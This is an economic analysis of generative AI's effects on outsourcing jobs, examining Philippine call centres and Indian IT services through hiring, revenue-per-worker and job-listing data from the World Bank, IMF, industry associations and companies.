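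According to the World Bank's review, some studies find that AI increases the services that rich countries buy from developing ones, some find no measurable effect, and some find losses. The largest losses are on online marketplaces. Gmyrek and colleagues cite Betai and Chen's study of one large marketplace, where most clients are in rich countries and most workers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, outsourced positions there fell by 39 per cent on average and the total value of contracts fell by 48 per cent. A small group of workers gained by moving to more complex tasks.

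Those figures probably exaggerate what has happened to outsourcing companies. A client can stop hiring freelancers immediately, whereas a contract with a call-centre company may run for years and include training, security and staff on call at night. Job postings in South Asia changed much less: the World Bank estimates that, after ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs at the upper quartile of exposure fell by 1.6 per cent relative to those at the lower quartile. The effect was larger at companies with international connections than at local ones, which fits the idea that multinationals can more easily move automated work across borders.

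The Remote Labor Index measures how much remote work AI can do by itself more directly than exposure scores, which rest on opinions about descriptions of tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

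The rise has made a practical difference. Suppose a company gives 100 projects to an agent and has professionals check every result and redo the failures. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, then at a success rate of 2.5 per cent the company needs as much human time as 107.5 projects would take, more than if it had never used the agent. At 41.3 per cent it needs only enough for 68.7 projects, a saving of almost a third before the cost of the AI.

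Even so, 41.3 per cent is not a forecast of the share of freelance or outsourcing jobs that will disappear, because the company in this example still needs people to check the work and handle the projects that fail. Output per worker rises by about 46 per cent, so employment would hold steady if clients ordered 46 per cent more projects and would fall by less than a third if the increase were smaller. A freelance project also ends with a product that someone can inspect, whereas a call-centre agent deals with a stream of callers, some of them angry or confused, and a mistake reaches the customer before anyone checks it. Companies must also sort out liability, data protection and existing contracts before they change suppliers.

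The index could also understate the effect on jobs. An agent that completes 90 per cent of a project may fail the test and still save a professional most of the work. Routine outsourcing tasks, such as copying invoices into a database, may also be easier for AI than the freelance projects. The index is best read as evidence that the limits of AI's ability are becoming a weaker barrier to displacement, so displacement depends more on cost, trust and demand.

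### Informal work and people without insurance

Informal work, such as street trading or casual labour, is work outside the system of contracts, taxes and social insurance. It is common in poorer countries. The World Bank reports that in low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

Gambacorta and colleagues warn that informal workers face a greater risk of automation and have weaker social protection and less access to training. Their warning about automation is less convincing than the one about protection. In 16 Latin American and African countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that almost all the exposed occupations with below-median incomes were in the lowest grade of exposure. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with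 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. AI is unlikely to replace street traders soon, and it may help them write advertisements or keep accounts.

Informal workers are more likely to feel the effects indirectly, when office workers who lose their jobs move into informal work. Someone without unemployment insurance can't spend months looking for a similar job, so a former claims clerk may drive a taxi or sell goods online within weeks. The added competition can lower the earnings of people already doing that work, even though AI does none of their tasks. Retraining is also harder to get after a job loss, because employers or learners themselves pay for most mid-career courses, and a person who loses a job loses both the employer's support and the income for fees.

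Young people whom companies never hire have even less protection, since redundancy pay and most unemployment insurance require a previous job. Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does the office work before poorer countries have created many office jobs. In today's rich countries, such jobs helped large numbers of women enter paid work and young people start careers. A bypass would remove a route to better-paid work, even though no one would lose an existing job.

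### Signs in the data

Moody's found no clear sign of displacement or productivity gains in India or the Philippines. The unemployment rate is a poor measure of displacement, because a former clerk who now drives a taxi counts as employed. Other figures are more useful, especially when read together. The table shows what to expect in an outsourcing industry if only one change is happening at a time.

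| Sign | AI displaces workers | AI raises productivity and demand keeps up | Foreign demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work completed per worker | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Revenue per worker | Rises, unless prices fall | Rises, unless prices fall | Flat or falls |
| Entry-level hiring | Falls | Steady or rises | Falls |
| Wages in exposed jobs | Grow more slowly or fall | Steady or rise | Grow more slowly or fall |
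| Hiring compared with less exposed jobs | Falls further | Similar or stronger | Similar |

Revenue per worker is the easiest of these to calculate from company accounts, but it can miss a productivity gain. If each agent handles 25 per cent more calls and the price of a call falls by 20 per cent, revenue per agent doesn't change, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. The agents have become more productive, but the benefit has gone to clients through lower prices. Revenue per worker can also rise for other reasons. A company that bills in dollars reports more revenue in rupees or pesos when the local currency weakens, and one that drops its lowest-priced contracts raises its average without making anyone more productive. Calls resolved or claims processed per hour would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish these figures.

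Entry-level hiring should show displacement early, because employers can cut it without dismissing anyone and new recruits tend to get the simpler tasks, which AI can take over first. In the call centre with 1,000 agents, hiring fell five times as much as employment. But companies also stop recruiting in ordinary downturns, so a fall in hiring doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

Wages help to show who is gaining. If companies want more of the workers who use AI, pay in exposed jobs should rise faster than elsewhere. Slower pay growth alongside rising output per worker would suggest displacement, or a fall in the value of experience. However, pay often adjusts slowly, and the average can mislead because a company that stops hiring beginners raises its average wage even if it gives nobody a rise.

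Comparing exposed jobs with similar but less exposed ones helps most to separate the effect of AI from other causes. If hiring falls by 15 per cent for exposed jobs and by 10 per cent for the less exposed ones, AI could account for only about five percentage points of the fall. An American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Gmyrek and colleagues summarise, made this kind of comparison. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each company as a whole. The adjustment came much more through fewer jobs than through lower pay.

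The World Bank reports a similar comparison of online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries. In the other countries, the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But many jobs in those countries are never advertised online, and an average across dozens of economies can hide a large change in one industry.

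Comparing employment in more and less exposed jobs can also misstate the effect of AI. If people displaced from exposed jobs move into less exposed ones, employment there rises and the gap between the two groups exaggerates the effect. The gap understates the effect if outsourcing workers lose income and spend less in local shops, because shop employment then falls too. Errors in the exposure scores usually reduce the gap as well, because they put some exposed jobs in the wrong group.

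## Philippine call centres and business outsourcing

The Philippine outsourcing industry has added workers every year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but its growth has slowed. It ended 2025 with about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue. Most of the figures come from two employers' associations. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) covers the whole industry, and the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP) covers contact centres. Both want to attract clients and investors, so they have a reason to present the industry as growing. This makes IBPAP's decision to cut its targets in July 2026 stronger evidence of a slowdown.

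The industry's revenue equals more than 8.5 per cent of GDP, according to Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM’s growth forecast* (2026). This figure somewhat overstates its contribution, because GDP counts only the value a company adds, while revenue also covers costs such as imported software. Context.ph reported that the trade department expected exports of $110.8 billion to $113.4 billion in 2025. If that total includes services as well as goods, outsourcing accounts for a little over a third of it. The industry employs only 3 to 4 per cent of the workforce, so a slump would hurt foreign earnings far more than employment.

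Contact centres employ 89 per cent of the industry's workers and earn about 85 per cent of its revenue, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). But CXAP's definition of the segment also includes accounting, human resources and "trust and safety" work, such as checking what people post online. Its totals therefore don't separate call handlers from back-office staff.

### What the IMF study measured

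Gambacorta and colleagues say in a BIS bulletin that early evidence from the Philippines points to negative effects. They cite a 2025 IMF working paper by Cucio and Hennig, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, which measures exposure to AI and does not count lost jobs.

Cucio and Hennig used the government's October 2022 labour force survey, which covers more than 80,000 workers in 436 occupations. They gave each occupation an exposure score from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and a complementarity score, which is higher where a human is likely to stay in charge. They classed an occupation as "high" on either measure if it scored above that measure's median.

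By this method, 36 per cent of Filipino workers are highly exposed. About 22 per cent of all workers have exposed jobs with high complementarity, such as teachers and managers. The other 14 per cent, including customer service agents and administrative clerks, have exposed jobs with low complementarity, which the paper describes as at risk of replacement. These jobs make up a larger share of employment in outsourcing than in any other service industry, because 73 per cent of the people in the survey's business-support category are contact-centre clerks. But the industry employs such a small share of the workforce that it can account for only about a fifth of the 14 per cent. Most of the rest work in other offices, many for the government.

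The survey took place a month before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show any jobs lost to ChatGPT or its successors. Cucio and Hennig call their analysis static, meaning that it leaves out how workers and companies will adapt. The median is also a rather arbitrary dividing line, because half of all occupations will always score above it, however good or bad AI is at the work. The 14 per cent figure is useful for finding which workers to watch, but not as a forecast.

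A 2017 study for the ILO, which Cucio and Hennig cite, estimated that 89 per cent of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation. But the industry's workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. The warning may have been premature, since the software of 2017 couldn't hold a conversation.

### The evidence of growth

CXAP counted 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. Revenue rose by about 7 per cent, to $33.9 billion. The association expects 1.73 million workers in 2026. Its president, Haidee Enriquez, told reporters that the growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement", according to Ayeng. Enriquez also runs two outsourcing companies, MicroSourcing and Beepo.

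The headcount rules out a collapse in employment, but it can't rule out displacement, because it shows only the net change. A company may need fewer people for password resets while it hires more for insurance claims.

Foreign companies are still opening offices in the Philippines. TP, one of the world's largest call-centre operators, opened its 29th Philippine site in October 2026 and said it would create more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that TP's competitor Concentrix has announced a site for 4,000 people and that Omega Healthcare has spoken of doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000. These hiring figures are plans, and companies publicise openings more readily than closures.

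### The argument that AI expands offshoring

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is one of the causes of this growth. As Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Slok argues that AI makes each call cheaper to handle, so companies serve more customers through more channels and end up needing more people. Slok calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The July 2026 issue of the trade magazine *Contact Center Pipeline* adds that AI lets offshore centres offer better service at a lower price, which makes it easier to move work out of rich countries.

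The mechanism is plausible, but it requires a large rise in the volume of work. Employment in Philippine contact centres grew by about 4 per cent in 2025. If AI had also raised each agent's output by 15 per cent, the gain in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the volume of work would have had to grow by about 20 per cent (1.04 × 1.15 = 1.196). Revenue grew by only 7 per cent, so the average price of a unit of work would have had to fall by about a tenth. That could have happened, but it is equally possible that AI barely changed output per agent and that demand grew by 4 per cent for ordinary reasons. The magazine mentions some of these, such as tariffs and rising wages, which push American companies to look for savings. Without figures for the number of calls and claims, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

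The timing doesn't support Slok's case either. Much of the doubling since 2016 came before generative AI. According to Ammachchi, employment grew by 8.2 per cent in 2023 and by about half that in 2025, when AI tools were better and more common. A strong Jevons effect should have made growth speed up, unless something else was holding it back.

Slok (2026) also points to unemployment in the Philippines, which fell from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 5 per cent in July 2026. This is weak evidence about outsourcing. The fall began during the pandemic and has not been steady, since Cucio and Hennig give a rate of 4.0 per cent for April 2024. More importantly, in a labour force of about 50 million, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points if the industry dismissed a tenth of its staff and none of them found other work. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide a rise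 that small.

### Signs of strain

IBPAP has cut its targets for 2028 sharply. In 2022 it aimed for $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers. Its new low scenario has $43.3 billion in revenue and 1.85 million workers, and its high scenario has $50.5 billion and 2.14 million, according to *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026). In the low scenario, the industry would employ fewer people than it did in 2025.

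Besides AI, IBPAP cites slower decisions by clients and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia, and its low scenario assumes problems with government policy, skills and infrastructure. The old target was also very ambitious. The economist JC Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that reaching it from the 2025 level would take growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, whereas the top of the new range needs about 4 per cent, close to the actual rate. Punongbayan also sees a risk in US proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. North America provides 70 per cent of the industry's business, so clients may delay expansion before any law passes.

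Evidence on entry-level jobs is limited, despite the worry about them. According to Zapanta in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said that AI trials had affected some entry-level jobs and that companies had moved those employees to other work. Even if all of them were moved, they may have filled vacancies that would otherwise have gone to new recruits. Speakers at a webinar held by the state think tank PIDS described falling demand for routine work, but this was expert opinion, not a count of Philippine vacancies. Annual figures on entry-level hiring would settle much of this, but neither association's headline figures include them.

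Surveys suggest that some companies have cut staff but most have not. Fortune (2025) reported that in an IBPAP survey published in late 2024, 56 per cent of companies were integrating AI and about 8 per cent had reduced staff. A year later, the research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 20 per cent had cut agents because of AI. Another 55 per cent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. Gartner presents this stability as good news for workers, but it can also mean that AI displaced workers without layoffs, because companies avoided hiring people they would once have needed.

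Official headcounts may be late to show some job losses, because Philippine law lets employers suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, an arrangement known as "floating status". Former employees of the American company TTEC allege that it did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, Ammachchi reports. They attribute the loss of work to the end of a contract with the telecoms company Verizon, and their complaint doesn't establish that AI played a part.

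Changes in billing could matter more than any of these. Clients have typically paid $12 to $16 an hour for a Philippine agent, but some now pay for each problem solved instead. *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (Ammachchi, 2026) cites the outsourcing adviser PITON-Global as saying that AI-assisted systems can cut the cost of a contact to between $0.50 and $1.50. PITON-Global gives the example of an online retailer with 1.2 million contacts a month, whose cost per resolved contact fell from $4.80 to $1.20 in six months. If every contact is resolved and the retailer pays its supplier these amounts, the monthly bill falls from $5.8 million to $1.4 million. The supplier would then need four times as much work to earn the same revenue.

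PITON-Global advises on such contracts, and one dramatic case may not be typical. Gartner's forecast is very different. It expects generative AI to cost more than $3 per resolved problem by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost today (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Part of the gap may come from what each firm counts. If software answers a customer for $1 but solves the problem only one time in three, each solution costs $3. Philippine agents are safest where the software often fails, because the client pays for the failed attempt and then for the agent.

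### How global employment can fall while the Philippines grows

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, is the most worrying evidence for the industry. Revelio sells workforce data compiled largely from public sources such as online professional profiles. It estimates that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, and the latest fall was the steepest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since the series began in 2009.

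The decline started in rich countries. American government figures show a similar fall of 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the April 2026 issue of Contact Center Pipeline.

Falls of this size elsewhere can easily outweigh Philippine growth. Suppose the world had 15 million call-centre workers at the peak, including 1.6 million in the Philippines. If the global total then fell by 5.3 per cent to 14.2 million while the Philippine workforce grew to 1.7 million, the number of workers in the rest of the world would have fallen by 6.7 per cent, from 13.4 million to 12.5 million. Some of the Philippine growth may result from the decline elsewhere, if companies closed centres in Ohio and sent the remaining calls to Manila.

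This only partly resolves the conflict, because Revelio Labs finds weakness in middle-income countries too. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there moved in line with other office and administrative work. Since then it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. This comparison is stronger evidence of displacement than total call-centre employment alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because companies were also moving customers to apps and websites at the time.

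Definitions probably explain part of the remaining difference. CXAP includes accountants and content moderators in its contact-centre total, so the total could rise even if fewer people were answering phones. Its latest full count also stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest quarter in Revelio's data. Online profiles are incomplete too, since an agent in a provincial city may not have one, or may not update it after leaving. And an average for middle-income countries combines those gaining jobs with those losing them. South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*), while Jamaica is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs (Sharma, 2026, *QA*).

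The research firm Cavell is more optimistic than Revelio. It estimates that the number of contact-centre agents worldwide will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, according to Sellers. But it also estimates that automation will keep another 1.9 million jobs from being created, more than half of the growth that would otherwise occur. Revelio's figures deserve more weight for the present because they describe what has already happened, while Cavell's are projections.

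Some companies are expanding in the Philippines while cutting labour costs elsewhere. TP, which opened the new site in October, also aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year worldwide through a programme of AI and cost reduction. A new office in Manila is therefore poor evidence that a company expects to employ more people overall.

### Revenue per worker

If AI were making the industry more productive, revenue per worker might be rising. The figures below combine IBPAP's totals and forecasts from Cruz with the 2023 figures in Cucio and Hennig and the 2025 headcount in Ayeng. The 2022 and 2024 revenue figures and the 2022 headcount are calculated backwards from published growth rates.

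| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Workers (million) | Revenue per worker ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32.5 | 1.57 | 20,700 |
| 2023 | 35.5 | 1.70 | 20,900 |
| 2024 | 38.1 | 1.82 | 20,900 |
| 2025 | 40.0 | 1.89 | 21,200 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 42.3 | 1.96 | 21,600 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 45.3 | 1.99 | 22,800 |

Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per worker rose by only about 1 per cent, and even that increase may come from rounding. A headcount of 1.7 million, if rounded to the nearest 100,000, could be off by 3 per cent in either direction. Press reports of job growth in 2025 also differ because of rounding. The increase is a little under 4 per cent with 1.89 million workers and 4.4 per cent with 1.9 million. CXAP's more precise figures show that revenue per contact-centre worker rose about 3 per cent in 2025, to roughly $20,200.

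NCB Capital Markets' *US 2026 GDP Growth Revised to 2.1% as US-Iran Conflict Extends* forecasts that American consumer prices will rise by an average of 3 per cent in 2026. If they had risen at that rate between 2023 and 2025, the buying power of revenue per worker would have fallen by nearly 5 per cent. Measuring productivity, however, means adjusting revenue for the price of outsourcing rather than consumer prices. If the price of a typical call or claim fell by a tenth, the average worker produced about 12 per cent more, and clients kept almost all of the benefit. If outsourcing prices rose by 3 per cent a year, output per worker fell. No published price series shows which case is closer to the truth.

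The figures would look much better in pesos because the currency has weakened, which is unrelated to AI. A dollar bought about 56 pesos in 2023, and the government's budget committee, DBCC (2026), now assumes 60 to 62. At 61, forecast revenue per worker in 2026 would be about 13 per cent higher than in 2023 in pesos, but only 3 per cent higher in dollars. A weaker peso helps companies pay local wages and may let them offer clients lower dollar prices, but it doesn't make workers more productive.

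IBPAP cut its jobs and revenue targets by almost exactly the same proportion, about 14 per cent in the high scenario and 26 per cent in the low one. Both scenarios imply revenue of roughly $23,500 per worker in 2028, almost the same as in the 2022 plan. If AI were expected to let fewer people earn the same revenue, the jobs target would have been cut by more than the revenue target. Either IBPAP expects little extra productivity from AI, or it expects clients to take the gain through lower prices.

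Moody's was therefore right that the Philippines is not a clear example of either trend. Employment is still growing, and its slowdown has too many possible causes to be clear evidence of displacement. The evidence for a productivity gain is even weaker, at least in the industry's accounts. That would change if the forecasts for 2027 came true, because revenue would grow by 7 per cent and employment by only 1.5 per cent, a gap too large for rounding to explain.

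## India's software and IT services

India sells mostly software work to foreign companies, whereas the Philippines sells mostly customer support. The Indian industry has about 6 million workers and produces about 7 per cent of GDP, according to Chris Kay (2026) of the Financial Times. Its five largest companies are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, which together employ more than a million people. These companies have grown slowly, and TCS made unusually large job cuts in 2025. By September 2026 all except Wipro were adding staff again. The clearest job losses are among experienced workers in routine roles, not among new graduates.

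### Billing by staff time

Indian IT companies recruit engineering graduates in bulk, train them and put them in teams under a few experienced engineers. Traditionally, the client pays for each person's time. A graduate costs the company much less than the client pays for their time, so a team with many juniors and few seniors is the most profitable. *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026) explains that companies accept that recruits produce little at first because training prepares them for more valuable work later.

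Suppose an IT services company has a client that needs 100 people to maintain its payments software. The 70 juniors each cost the company $10 an hour, and the client pays $25 an hour for each of them. The 30 seniors each cost $28, and the client pays $40. An AI coding tool then raises each junior's output by 40 per cent, which is within the range that Gambacorta and colleagues report for junior developers, but leaves the seniors' output unchanged.

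| | Before AI | With AI, same work | With AI, 20 per cent more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Seniors | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Client pays per hour | $2,950 | $2,450 | $2,940 |
| Company keeps per hour | $1,410 | $1,110 | $1,332 |

In the last column, the client orders 20 per cent more software, but the company has slightly less revenue, makes 6 per cent less profit and employs ten fewer juniors. AI has removed the hours of work on which the company earned the most. The client would have to order 40 per cent more work for all 70 juniors to keep their jobs.

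Clients who know that AI has made the work quicker also ask for lower rates. If the client in the last column gets 10 per cent off, the company keeps $1,038 an hour, about a quarter less than before AI. BNP Paribas reviewed the results of 15 Indian IT companies in November 2026 and reported that clients "demand pass-back of the productivity gains", as quoted in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). These demands are indirect evidence that the gains exist, even if the companies don't keep them.

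The example assumes that AI replaces the work of juniors, but it could instead replace the work of the people above them. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI helped beginners most. If a graduate with a good tool can do work that used to take five years' experience, a company may keep its juniors and cut the more expensive staff above them. The staffing figures for 2025 and 2026 look more like this second case.

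### The job cuts at TCS

In July 2025 TCS said it would cut about 2 per cent of its workforce, about 12,000 people, mostly at middle and senior levels. The Quint (2025) reported that the company's headcount fell by 19,755, from 613,069 in June to 593,314 in September. The Wire put the fall 66 per cent above the layoffs TCS had projected. The company also took a charge of 11.35 billion rupees (about $130 million), according to PTI's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025).

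That comparison mixes planned dismissals (12,000) with the net change in headcount after all joiners and leavers are counted (19,755). In October 2025 TCS's head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, said the company had let go about 6,000 people, mainly at middle and senior levels, after failing to find them other roles. A union, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, accused the company of playing down the redundancies, People Matters reported.

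Ordinary resignations could account for the difference. About 13.3 per cent of TCS employees leave each year, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). TCS could therefore shrink by roughly 20,000 people a quarter by not replacing those who leave. The figures do not show how many people resigned because they expected to be dismissed.

Reports that the leading companies together added almost no staff between April and December 2025 are plausible. The five largest gained only 3,097 people from April to September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS then lost more than 8,795 from October to December, judging from its later headcounts, so the five could have grown over the nine months only if the other four added at least 5,700 people in that last quarter. But much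 of the weakness came from TCS. Without its fall between July and September, the five would have gained about 22,900 people from April to September.

### Recruitment in 2026

Between April and September 2026 the five companies added 16,055 people. TCS added 13,537 and the other four only about 2,500 combined. The table combines staffing figures from Business Standard and Dhruvaraj with growth rates, excluding exchange-rate changes, from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

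| | TCS | Infosys | Wipro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, July–September 2026, on the previous quarter | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Change in staff, July–September 2026 | +4,258 | +4,480 | Large fall |
| Graduates who joined, April–September 2026 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduates expected in the full year | 25,000 | 20,000 | At least 7,500 |

About 24,000 graduates joined TCS in six months while its total staff rose by 13,537. The number of other employees therefore fell by about 10,500, assuming few of the recruits left. Similarly, Infosys took on 8,000 graduates, but its workforce grew by only about 4,500.

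Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 per cent a year, while IT hiring as a whole has fallen by 3 per cent. Sharma did not say how many of the layoffs AI caused, but her account fits the companies' own figures.

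Graduate recruitment is still modest for companies of this size. The 25,000 graduates TCS expects this year would replace less than a third of the people who leave it annually. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported in October that the biggest companies were hiring far fewer graduates. Graduate hiring may have fallen over several years even though TCS is growing again. Wipro still has most of its planned intake to come, and a company can easily postpone starting dates.

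### Revenue per worker

TCS's results for the year to March 2026 show how exchange rates can make productivity appear to rise. Revenue was $30.0 billion (TCS, 2026), or 2,670 billion rupees (Business Today, 2026). Both sources also give the change from the previous year in "constant currency", which converts both years' revenue at the same exchange rates.

| Revenue measured in | Change in revenue | Approximate change in revenue per worker |
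|---|---|---|
| Rupees | +4.6% | +9.7% |
| US dollars | −0.5% | +4.4% |
| Constant currency | −2.4% | +2.4% |

The last column allows for the 4.7 per cent fall in staff between June 2025 and March 2026. The average workforce over the year fell by less than that, so all three figures are probably too high, and the constant-currency gain may be close to zero. The company's output per worker therefore appears to have risen by almost 10 per cent or hardly at all, depending on the currency.

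More recent figures have the same problem. In the quarter to September 2026, TCS's revenue per worker in rupees was about 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the rupee had weakened further. TCS also hired more subcontractors, who add to revenue but do not count as staff.

Profit is also an unclear sign of AI's effect. The company's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose by 0.7 percentage points to 25 per cent, the highest in four years. AI may have helped, but so did the weaker rupee, because the company earns mostly foreign currency and pays much of its staff in rupees. Free Press Journal's *IT Sector Faces Muted Q2 Results* (2026) reports that the weaker rupee helped the industry as a whole.

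The companies also report their revenue from AI work. TCS's annualised AI revenue rose from $2.3 billion in early 2026 to $3.1 billion by September. Infosys reported that AI made up 8.2 per cent of its revenue in *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1; Resilient Operating Margin of 21.1%* (2026). EconoTimes warns that the companies define AI revenue differently, and the figure measures sales rather than productivity. Some of this work replaces older contracts, which BNP Paribas says are shrinking.

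Gaurav Vasu, founder of the research firm UnearthInsight, argues that employment is still growing largely in line with revenue, at 3 to 4 per cent compared with revenue growth of 2 to 4 per cent. If he is right, AI has not yet let the industry as a whole grow without hiring.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

Clients were spending cautiously before the latest AI tools appeared. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes the weakness to economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension as well as AI-related pressure on prices. In the quarter of the big staff reduction, TCS's revenue was 3.3 per cent lower than a year earlier in constant currency, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. With its sales falling, TCS would probably have cut jobs even without AI.

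Most of that decline came from customers in India. Over the full year, TCS's revenue from them fell by 28.6 per cent. They had provided 8.6 per cent of total revenue, so the drop reduced the total by about 2.5 per cent, which accounts for the whole annual fall. A drop that steep in one country probably means that a large contract ended. Revenue from North America, almost half of the total, rose by 0.2 per cent. Infosys reported revenue growth of 3.1 per cent for the same year in *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026). Since both companies use similar AI tools, some of the difference in their growth must have causes other than AI.

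Over-hiring during the pandemic is a weaker explanation for 2026. Indian suppliers recruited heavily then to serve companies that were moving their business online. Kay reports that the leading companies now have 5 to 6 per cent fewer staff than in 2023, which could be a correction. But with about 13 per cent of employees leaving each year, a company that replaced nobody would clear a surplus of that size in about five months. Over-hiring therefore doesn't explain why a company still has too many people three years later, though it can explain why some of them have the wrong skills.

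Multinationals also have their own Indian offices, called "global capability centres", which do work they might otherwise buy from an IT company. If a foreign bank ends a contract with an Indian supplier and hires 500 engineers in Hyderabad itself, the supplier needs 500 fewer people but India loses no jobs. Some engineers may simply change employer. Pokharna counts these offices among the main routes by which educated young Indians have entered formal work. TCS has a contract with an American retail and pharmacy chain that includes setting up such centres.

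The staff numbers of the five large companies may therefore make Indian IT employment look weaker than it is. Multinationals seldom publish separate headcounts for India, so the size of the shift is hard to measure. Their Indian offices also cut jobs. Kay reports that, according to an Indian union, the American software company Oracle dismissed about 10,000 people in India in March.

### Studies of job advertisements

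Comparing occupations can remove some of these other causes. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses 28 million online job listings from 2020 to 2025. It scores each occupation for exposure and complementarity, as Cucio and Hennig did for the Philippines, and tests whether listings for more exposed occupations fell further after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The method controls for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all of them in the same month.

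Listings fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar jobs that AI could most easily replace, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *White-collar job listings see 20% drop due to AI*, a repost of a news report on the study. These jobs include software developers and accountants. Listings for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators. Lawyers, teachers and architects are also highly exposed but harder to replace, and their listings followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

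This result looks much larger than the 1.6 per cent fall in the World Bank's later *World Development Report 2026*. The later figure compares jobs with high and low exposure to AI, whether or not AI is likely to replace the worker, which probably explains most of the gap. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI could erode India's outsourcing advantage, warns WB report*, describes the 1.6 per cent figure as a fall in all South Asian postings, omitting the comparison with low-exposure jobs.

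The 20 per cent fall is the best evidence of displacement in the region, but it probably exaggerates the effect of AI. The study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of another shock that hit only software and outsourcing, and the pandemic technology boom was ending at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Job listings fell immediately, before most companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. The comparison with lawyers and teachers doesn't solve this, because those professions had no similar boom. The data end in early 2025, so they don't cover the much better coding tools of the past year.

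Online listings also miss many of the jobs that new graduates get, because TCS and Wipro recruit on university campuses. A fall in listings for software developers may therefore reflect weaker demand for experienced people who change employers.

In *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, contrasts the fall in outsourcing job listings with a surge in India's exports of computer services. A productivity gain would produce this pattern, but so would multinationals expanding their Indian offices and recruiting by other means, because work for a foreign parent company counts as an export. Ohnsorge concludes that younger workers with fairly good qualifications lost jobs, but her evidence on advertised vacancies and exposure to AI is stronger than her evidence on dismissals.

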